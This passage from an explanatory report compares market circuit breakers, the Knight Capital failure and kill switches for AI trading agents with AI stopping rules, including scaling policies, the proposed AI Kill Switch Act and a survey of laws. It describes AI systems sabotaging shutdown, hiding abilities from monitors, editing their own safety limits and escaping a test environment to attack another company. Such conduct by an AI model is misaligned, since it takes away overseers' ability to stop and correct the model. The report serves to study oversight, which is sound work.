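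Most of the favorable assessments also come from interested parties. The Working Group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, which administer the rule, with advisers from firms such as BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley. The Federation is the exchanges' trade group. This doesn't make their figures wrong, and nobody else had such detailed data. The advisers' firms also had reason to complain if the halts had gone badly, because they lose business when trading stops. But the Group built on the work of an earlier task force, which had avoided recommending changes unless it found a definite fault, and that approach favors the existing rule.

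The task force's treatment of the morning halts shows how this worked in practice. It considered three alternatives:

- starting the rule at 9:45 a.m.
- using a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes
- treating an overnight fall in futures as if the 7% threshold had already been reached, so that only a 13% fall would halt trading

After March 9, several task force members doubted that such early halts made sense, but by the end of the month they had got used to them. The task force kept the rule because traders now understood it, the first minutes of trading are often the most volatile, and the next shock might come at 9:29, just before the market opens. The last reason is the best one, because a rule designed for the mornings of March 2020 would protect the market less on a morning when nobody had time to prepare.

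### What the SEC made permanent

The 7% rule was still a pilot program in 2020. The NYSE applied in July 2021 to make it permanent, relying on the Working Group's study. In September the SEC opened proceedings on whether to approve the proposal, because it included no ongoing check on whether the rule still suited the market and did not require the exchange itself to take part in tests. The NYSE added both the following February.

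The SEC approved the amended rule on March 16, 2022, two years after the halt of March 16, 2020. It accepted that the four halts had worked mechanically and had done no apparent harm, but it called the evidence that they reduced volatility inconclusive. The SEC considered this record sufficient because the rule is meant to stop trading so that people can assess the situation, and it had done that each time.

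The order added duties to the permanent rule. Designated trading firms must join at least one test a year and report any halt message they can't process. After any halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis with recommendations. They must also review the rule whenever the market falls more than 5%, even if trading doesn't halt, and whenever one of them changes its reopening procedure. The fall of nearly 6% on April 4, 2025, required such a review.

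The regulators of 1988 also expected regular reviews, but that expectation was easy to ignore, and the thresholds stayed unchanged for eight years while the Dow tripled. The new duty to review applies automatically after specified events, including near misses, which reviews held only after halts would not cover.

### South Korea's ten or eleven halts

South Korea has had the most recent market-wide halts. Trading stops for 20 minutes if its main index, the KOSPI, falls 8% below the previous close and stays there for one minute. The halt on June 26, 2026 was the fifth that year and the eleventh ever, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026).

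More halts followed. After one on November 6, the news agency Yonhap's count for the year was ten, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026) reported eleven.

The KOSPI moved differently after each halt. On March 9 it began to recover and was down 6.49% by 2:30 p.m. (Financial News, *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker*, 2026). On November 6 it closed down 6.02%, though the government had held an emergency meeting in the meantime (International Business Times Australia, *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*). On July 28 more selling followed the halt, and the index closed down 10.84% (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market*). The market halted again the next day, its first halts on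 two consecutive days (Park, *KOSPI and KOSDAQ Fall 8% During Trading Hours for Two Consecutive Days*, 2026).

Korea also has a milder measure, called a sidecar, that takes effect before a full halt. If index futures move 5% for at least a minute, the exchange suspends computerized program trading in that direction for five minutes, while ordinary orders continue. The exchange had done this 43 times on the main market that year by July 30, compared with 26 times in the 2008 crisis, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026). On July 28 and 29, prices kept falling after the sidecar and triggered the full halt. Critics told the newspaper that orders pile up during the five minutes and that traders rush to trade before the next suspension. Shin Se-don, an economist, replied that an overheated market was bound to correct, but neither he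 nor the critics offered a test of their claims.

The index used to trigger halts is part of the trouble. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI computers, account for more than half of the KOSPI's weight. Suppose the two make up exactly half and fall 12% while everything else falls 4%. The index is then down 8%, and trading stops in hundreds of companies whose shares have fallen only 4%. The real falls were often broader than that, and on June 26 every other leading stock was down too. Still, when two companies dominate the index, news about one industry can halt the whole market. The Working Group preferred the S&P 500 to narrower indexes partly because it covers so many companies and industries.

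Korea's thresholds are percentages, so they did not drift with the level of the index as the old US point thresholds did, even though the KOSPI more than doubled between the end of 2025 and June 22 and then lost more than half its value. By the morning of November 23 it had fallen to 4,211, slightly below where it started the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). However, percentage thresholds do not adjust for how much an index normally moves. An 8% fall is an emergency in a quiet year, but in 2026 the Korean market had one about every month, and the exchange had no rule for deciding whether emergencies had become more frequent or the threshold had become too low.

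## Knight Capital and switches that stop one trading program

On August 1, 2012, a faulty software update made the broker Knight Capital send millions of unwanted orders to US exchanges. In about 45 minutes, the firm built up positions that cost it more than $460 million. The fault was in one firm's program, so the useful response was to stop that program and let everyone else keep trading.

### August 1, 2012

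The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case against the firm. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. A Knight router called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them out to be traded.

The router still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched the feature on again, it would no longer stop when the order was complete.

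In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code to handle small investors' orders in an NYSE program that was due to start on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. On July 27 Knight began installing the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

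The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending new orders for customers who already had their shares. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

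Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Going back to the previous version is a common remedy for a bad update, but here the previous version contained the fault, so the seven servers began to run Power Peg too.

By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other stocks, which it did not own and would have to buy back. The eventual loss was more than $10 million for each minute of trading.

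Knight had a limit that should have caught this, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions collected in an account that was not supposed to exceed $2 million, and they reached $6.65 billion. If they had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the limit within the first second. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen soon after the opening. The screen showed trades only after they had happened, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

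The SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down at a loss limit. In a smaller accident the previous October, a desk left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

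### Why market halts were little help

Knight was buying and selling in almost equal amounts, which pushed some stocks up and others down. Much of the effect would therefore have cancelled out in the index that triggers a market-wide halt.

Halts in single stocks were only a slightly better fit. Price bands did not exist until the following April, and the 2010 rule they replaced halted a stock only after a 10% move within five minutes. According to the SEC, Knight's trades helped move 75 stocks by more than 5%, and 37 of those by more than 10%. But the router traded for 45 minutes, and a stock that rises 12% at an even pace over that time moves only about 1.3% in any five minutes.

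Some prices may have moved fast enough in bursts to trigger a pause, but the router could have kept trading the other 153 stocks and resumed trading the paused one five minutes later. Knight's loss was about 7% of its combined positions, so prices did not have to move very far to ruin the firm. A halt broad enough to stop the router would also have stopped trading in thousands of unaffected stocks.

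### Blocking orders and cutting off a firm

US rules already required a control aimed at the firm itself. The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block orders that look wrong in price or size, appear to be duplicates, or would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

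Most of Knight's checks came before orders reached the router, so they could not catch an error that the router made. One check limited the prices of outgoing orders, but it did not cover orders that had arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had. In its compliance review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule, according to a press release from the SEC (2013).

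The effect of a control depends heavily on where it acts. In an invented example, a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares at $50. A faulty router buys them in lots of 100 but keeps sending ten orders a second after the customer's order is filled, and each one trades immediately.

| Control | When it acts | Unwanted shares | Cost of those shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software compares orders sent with the customer's order | Before the eleventh order leaves | 0 | $0 |
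| Software enforces a $2 million limit for the firm | Before the order that would break the limit leaves, after 40 seconds | 39,000 | $1.95 million |
| An employee sees the position and disconnects the router | After ten minutes | 599,000 | $29.95 million |

The first two controls block an order before it can do harm, while the third is a halt after harm is visible. The SEC said Knight lacked a comparison like the one in the first row. The control in the second row works even if nobody knows there is a fault, but it must count orders that are on their way as well as completed trades, which Knight's position limits did not do.

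Blocking also sometimes stops legitimate orders, such as a large order that a customer really wants. But such a mistake delays one order at one firm, so the firm can set a much tighter threshold than an exchange could set for the whole market.

A kill switch cancels a program's or firm's waiting orders and refuses new ones when earlier checks have missed a problem. An EU regulation called RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before they go out and to have a kill function that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*). A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, and Knight had over 4 million of those.

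An exchange can also operate a kill switch, which cuts off a firm without relying on the software that has just failed. But an exchange sees only the orders that reach it. Knight's router sent orders to several trading venues, none of which could see the firm's total position or compare its orders with what customers had asked for. The firm has that information, which is a reason to have a switch there as well as at the exchange.

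A switch that a person has to press can still be too slow. The law firm WilmerHale (*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*) advised brokers to have controls that automatically halt a system when it behaves abnormally. At Knight, the ignored $2 million limit could have been the trigger.

A kill switch also needs a different reopening rule from a market halt. If an exchange had cut Knight off for fifteen minutes and then let it back in, the router would have resumed sending unwanted orders unless someone had first found and removed the old code.

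### The Bank of England and AI trading agents

Financial regulators are now asking whether such controls will be enough for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own. In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, considered what would happen if agents traded in financial markets. Her main worry about trading was herding. If many agents react the same way to the same event, they could make a market fall worse.

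Limits on one firm do little to prevent herding, because every agent can stay within its own limit while they all sell at once. Breeden therefore raised the possibility of guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to oversee every action an agent takes, which makes automatic controls more important.

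The Bank of England has not proposed a rule for kill switches, although they made the headline of Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden listed market-wide guardrails as one question for research, along with whether markets are resilient enough and whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents. She gave no trigger or threshold. The Bank is working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. It had already told Parliament in an April letter that its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In the same letter, it rejected a committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

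How urgent this is depends on who uses the agents. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. Small investors may be moving faster. By September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents, according to Wang and Saxena.

### Stopping an agent or selling its shares

Wang and Saxena, computer scientists at Texas A&M University, built a simulation of the kind of herding Breeden described. They first reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents based on large language models. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to reason about it. Code was available for seven of the designs, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

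The researchers then asked three commercial models what they would do with 300 shares in various situations. One situation included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company. Two of the models sold every time the headline appeared, and the third sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

Next they put agents that behaved like these models into an artificial market for a single stock. Each agent held 300 shares and made one decision every four minutes, the time a popular open-source design took to decide. The stock's true value stayed at $100, and other traders bought below that price and sold above it. The market was about as deep as a thinly traded stock's.

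The researchers tested three shocks: the fake headline, a large sale spread over ten minutes, and a bigger, faster sale that reproduced the size of the 2010 flash crash. They also tested two controls outside the model. The first, called the "fast path", froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The second control imposed hard limits, which capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped any agent that had lost 3% from trading.

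The table shows the average deepest fall in price, using the behavior of the model that sold most readily, DeepSeek.

| Setting | Fake headline | Large sale | Sale like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, price bands | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

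Price bands did little to limit the headline's effect because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, and the five-minute average price that sets the band fell as they arrived. With 200 or 400 agents, the headline never caused a pause in 300 runs.

When the researchers gave the agents stop-loss orders, so that they sold at a 3% loss instead of ceasing to trade, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks.

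The reason is in the simulation's numbers. In calm conditions, selling 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. Suppose all 400 agents bought at $100. If 25 sell at once, the price drops by $3, to $97, and every other agent has lost 3% and sells too. Sales by all 400 would lower the price by $48 before other traders could respond, and in the simulation each sale lowers the price more when prices are volatile. Portfolio insurance had the same weakness in 1987.

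Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that when many agents trade the same stock, an agent that reaches its loss limit should stop trading and keep its shares. This rule could trap investors in a falling stock, so the researchers tested it by cutting the stock's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With both controls, the price settled at almost exactly the new value.

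That test answers the objection for a single piece of bad news in a market where other traders always know what the stock is worth. It does not cover a company whose value keeps falling for weeks, or investors who bought with borrowed money and can't wait. In those cases, someone other than the halted agent has to be able to sell.

Other assumptions may overstate how likely crashes are. Real agents don't all work on the same four-minute cycle. When the researchers gave each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%. With 600 agents, it caused a crash in 97% of runs. A deeper market also takes more agents to crash. The advantage of stopping over selling depends less on these assumptions than the crash rates do, because it requires only that agents have similar loss limits and hold enough shares to move the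 price.

The controls also caused false halts. In an hour with no shock, the fast path halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. Agents based on Google's Gemini traded more, so it halted them 2.4 times, freezing trading for about 24 minutes. Raising the threshold reduced the 2.4 halts to 1.5. Halts this frequent hardly matter to an investor who trades once a day, but they would be intolerable for a whole market.

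### Losses that cannot be undone

Wang and Saxena's controls work because a falling price gives some warning. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) ask what happens without warning. They work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, and they call their paper preliminary. They use a mathematical model with illustrative numbers and do not study real agents.

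In the model, an agent's risk can drift towards a limit while monitors check it at intervals. A halt works if monitors can detect the drift and trigger a reaction before the risk reaches the limit. For example, suppose a trading agent would take 20 seconds to break its borrowing limit. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second detects the problem well before then, in about 3.5 seconds on average. By the same formula, a monitor that checks every 30 seconds would take over 17 minutes.

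The model treats irreversible acts, such as sending a payment, separately. It assumes that they happen in an instant and at random, at an average rate Λ that depends only on which actions are available to the agent. Nothing that monitors or operators do while the agent is running changes that rate. The chance of at least one such act in a period of length *T* is then:

chance of an irreversible loss = 1 − e^(−Λ*T*)

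If Λ is 0.02 a year, the chance of at least one such loss in five years is 9.5%, whether the operator has one monitor or a hundred. Removing enough of the agent's permissions to halve Λ lowers the chance to 4.9%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against such losses, and give the example of a hard limit that blocks an oversized order before it reaches the exchange.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the conclusion follows directly from the assumption, so the question is when the assumption holds. They name one exception. A monitor may be able to stop an act that takes time to become final, such as a payment that settles the next day or needs a second confirmation. They count such delays as prevention, because someone has to build them in beforehand.

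Each of Knight's trades was irreversible, but the loss came from millions of them, and a halt after one minute would have avoided most of it. There was also a warning before the first bad trade, in e-mails that began 89 minutes before the market opened. Anyone who had read them and disconnected the router could have prevented the whole loss. The model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that stopping an agent that looks faulty today does not change the chance of an irreversible act tomorrow.

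Monitoring can therefore help when harm builds up gradually or shows signs in advance. But a kill switch would come too late for a single act that gives no warning and is immediately irreversible. An operator who cannot tell beforehand which kind of failure to expect needs both limits on what the program can do and a way to stop it.

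## Written stopping rules for AI: company policies and bills

Trading controls are triggered by prices, orders and losses, which a computer can count. AI developers and legislators have had to use other triggers. Company policies mostly use a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer promises to strengthen safeguards or stop. Bills and laws mostly use incidents, meaning things a system has already done.

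A capability threshold can trigger a halt before any harm occurs, which matters if the first harmful act can't be undone. But nobody can observe a capability directly, so a company has to infer it from tests and may still be unsure afterwards. People can observe an incident directly, though they may argue about what kind it was.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the first version, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards (Anthropic, 2023). Scaling meant making models more capable, with more computing power or better methods. The company wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that this pledge was perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

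The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths, or if it passed 50% of a set of tests of whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

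That 50% threshold looks much like the 7% in the stock market rule, and the policy included the other parts of a halt too. Anthropic would run the tests. It had to protect a level 3 model against theft before training it, and show that expert testers could not get the model to help cause a catastrophe before releasing it. A pause would last until Anthropic met those requirements.

The 50% threshold lasted thirteen months, until October 2024, when Anthropic turned the self-copying test into a checkpoint. A model that passed it would get more testing instead of automatically needing level 3 safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had concluded that abilities at that level did not require those safeguards. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was well short of each threshold, because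 fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious. Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, which the new policy extended to six months.

US exchanges kept their 1988 thresholds unchanged for eight years while the market outgrew them. Anthropic revised its rule much faster, but each revision loosened it.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Such a rule produces more false alarms but misses fewer models that are over the threshold. Anthropic could tolerate false alarms at level 3 because they required safeguards it could build, and it activated those safeguards that same month.

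Other thresholds were harder to judge. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

### What version 3.0 promises instead

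Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now commits to delaying its work only in certain competitive situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
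| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay |

A model is highly capable if it could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

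Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all finish such a model in the same month, and Anthropic can't yet show that its own is safe. Anthropic has promised to wait if both rivals have strong safety cases. If even one of them doesn't, the promise lapses and Anthropic may go ahead.

The trigger is therefore harder to measure than it was in 2023, when Anthropic only had to judge its own models. It now also has to judge how close its competitors are and how good their safety arguments are, and it concedes that it will often lack the information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, Anthropic's board and a trust that helps govern the company must also approve it. Outside experts review some of the company's risk reports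 and publish their comments, but Anthropic decides whether its own safety argument is strong enough to end a delay.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in the announcement. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such studies finish. Governments had also moved more slowly on safety than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the stricter safeguards seemed to be more than any single company could achieve alone. RAND, a research institute, had described the tightest standard of security for a model's files as "currently not possible".

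Competition was the main reason Anthropic eased its safety restrictions. In its new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

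The ambiguity of the tests explains less than it seems to. The 2025 policy already required Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed when unsure, and by its own account it did so. The ambiguity did weaken its attempt to persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. An ambiguous measurement can still work as a trigger if the response isn't too burdensome. Anthropic had found the burden of adding its level 3 safeguards manageable, but at higher levels the response might have been a long pause that no competitor shared.

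The best objection to the change is in Anthropic's own 2023 policy. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic didn't count other developers' models when it measured how much danger its own model added, so a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable. Version 3.0 largely gives up that principle. Anthropic can answer that pausing alone does little good if someone else builds the same thing a few months later. Nobody knows how often that would be true, and Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

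In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) objects instead that the policy, by then at version 3.4, covers delays in developing and releasing models but has no provision for stopping one that is already running.

Anthropic can still make discretionary halts. It added a sentence to that effect in April 2026, and according to Perez, it later disclosed that it had paused its own training in this way twice that year.

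### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability. A model with High ability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical ability could open up unprecedented routes. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before releasing it, and for a Critical model while still developing it.

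For the Critical level, Perez also quotes OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This condition for resuming development is weak because OpenAI can meet it just by deciding what the safeguards should be. If it does so before a model reaches the threshold, it doesn't have to halt development at all.

OpenAI's policy was tested in August 2026, while the company was developing a model called GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 the company reported that Astra had done so well in preliminary cybersecurity evaluations that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". According to Perez, OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls. It continued developing the model but moved it into isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools.

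OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, and a restricted release followed.

The threshold imposed conditions rather than a stop. In August, activities could continue if they met the stronger controls. In September, OpenAI released the model with restrictions instead of withholding it. A stock exchange that followed this principle would respond to a 7% fall by tightening its checks on orders while letting trading continue.

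That may have been sensible. If the controls can contain a dangerous model, also stopping its development would sacrifice a lot for little added safety. But safety then depends on controls that OpenAI both designs and judges. Whether OpenAI kept its written commitment depends on whether it had specified its Critical safeguards in time. That is much harder for an outsider to check than whether a stock exchange halted trading after a 7% fall.

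After testing its most capable model, OpenAI, like Anthropic, could say only that it had not ruled out a dangerous ability. Any capability threshold therefore needs a rule for inconclusive test results. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one, and OpenAI in effect adopted a milder one in August, when it tightened controls because a dangerous ability was possible.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the other large developer's policy in Perez's study, is more limited. Under the framework, the company withholds a model from release if its risk is unacceptable, so this policy doesn't cover models already in use either.

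### The AI Kill Switch Act

Companies wrote these policies for themselves and can rewrite them. A bill in the US Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the government order a stop. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9917, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor.

The sponsor's draft, dated ten days earlier, covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. A system is covered only if its developer or operator also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill could therefore exclude a very capable model that a company kept to itself, though the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

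Four kinds of "covered incident" could trigger an order:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
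- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

Only the triggers for deaths and damage have numerical thresholds. Deaths are easy to count, but a halt that requires ten deaths comes too late to prevent them, and estimating the damage could take months. The other triggers can apply before anyone gets hurt, but someone has to decide what the system was trying to do. Read literally, the loss-of-control trigger is also very broad. It arguably covers an AI agent that deletes a customer's files because it misunderstood an instruction, since nobody intended the goal it pursued.

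The bill deals with this breadth by leaving the decision to officials. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary "may" order the company to act in proportion to it. The order could suspend certain accounts, cut off all users or shut the system down. Officials could order a halt only after such an incident, and even a clear case would not trigger one automatically.

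None of the four counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where testers deliberately provoke bad behavior. In July 2026, shortly before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The draft does not settle whether that attack would have been exempt. OpenAI could have argued that it happened during structured testing, and the government could have replied that a test is no longer structured once the agents have left it.

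Its deadlines are also long for an emergency power. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, whereas Knight Capital's router did its damage in 45 minutes. The government could act sooner if it heard of the incident some other way, which might well happen after a public disaster but perhaps not after a case of concealment.

The company would have to obey an order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, and notify users where it could. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would be treated as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

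Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is almost 15 times the daily revenue from an AI system that earns $500 million a year, but about 15% of the daily revenue from one that earns $50 billion. The largest developers might therefore find it cheaper to pay while they fought the order in court.

The draft has no reopening rule. Orders do not expire, and no test or repair would oblige the Secretary to lift one. The draft gives a company that missed the 48-hour limit and lost in court no procedure for showing that it has fixed the fault.

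The bill does provide for smaller steps. In writing rules on what companies must be able to do, the department would have to consider slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The smaller steps would make a false halt much less harmful, because falling back on last year's model would disrupt a hospital far less than losing its AI system altogether.

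Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The bill would provide that guarantee even if the Secretary never issued an order. It went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and by September 20 The Indian Express (2026) described it as stalled. It had not become law when Perez finished his article on October 4.

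### California, and two rules with numbers

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill called S.B. 1047. According to Perez, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model fully, including any training in progress and every modified copy under their control. They would also have had to state in advance the conditions for a shutdown.

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and told it to consider a kill switch. The order sets no trigger for a shutdown and doesn't shut down any system. The Indian Express lists some difficulties with a kill switch: AI services run with backups in many data centers, power grids and financial systems may depend on them, and hackers might get control of the switch.

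Legislators have written much more precise rules for individual users. Under the PAUSE Act, a California bill of 2026, if a user sent a companion chatbot two credible messages within 72 hours saying they were in crisis, the company would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the second message in context and decided what to do. The bill failed, but it had nearly every part of a circuit breaker: something to count, a threshold, a required action and a condition for resuming.

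A Chinese technical document from 2024 has a similar rule for misuse, which requires providers to suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

In both cases, somebody has already decided what counts as a crisis message or unlawful material, and a mistake interrupts one person's use of a chatbot. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, had to describe kinds of misbehavior that few people had seen, and an order under it might cut off millions of users at once.

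### What forty AI rules require

Perez looked for stopping requirements in forty laws, orders, technical standards and company policies on AI, mainly from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had a binding requirement: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

The count depends partly on what Perez included. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires the company to end a conversation. Counting them as one law would make the result seven out of 28. He also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, some of which let officials suspend automated vehicles. The law as a whole therefore provides more ways to stop AI systems than his figure suggests, but general-purpose systems fall mostly under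 the laws he surveyed.

Even the seven are limited. California's law, for instance, concerns labels on AI-generated content. If a business licenses an AI system and alters it so that it can no longer add the label, the provider must revoke that business's license within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

By Perez's count, only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it is operating. The EU requires a high-risk system to have a stop button or similar means to "come to a halt in a safe state". The company using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk, but no public authority may press the button. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent death or injury. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely, with no organization behind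 it, would work in an emergency. Vietnam's law is the clearest about who does what. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can themselves order a suspension or recall.

None of the forty documents fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. The EU AI Act does not define a safe state. Legislators have barely begun to develop rules for restarting AI systems, while market regulators spent decades improving their rules for reopening trading.

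Stopping an AI agent is also harder than closing an exchange because an agent doesn't run in a single place. Perez lists six points where someone could intervene: the model, the agent's connections to other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. If the model's developer cuts off its output, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it already has. If the operator shuts down the program, somebody can start it again elsewhere. No law in his survey covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for stopping an agent at several points together. US markets were in roughly the same position on October 20, 1987, when each exchange decided for itself what to halt.

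### What has stopped AI systems so far

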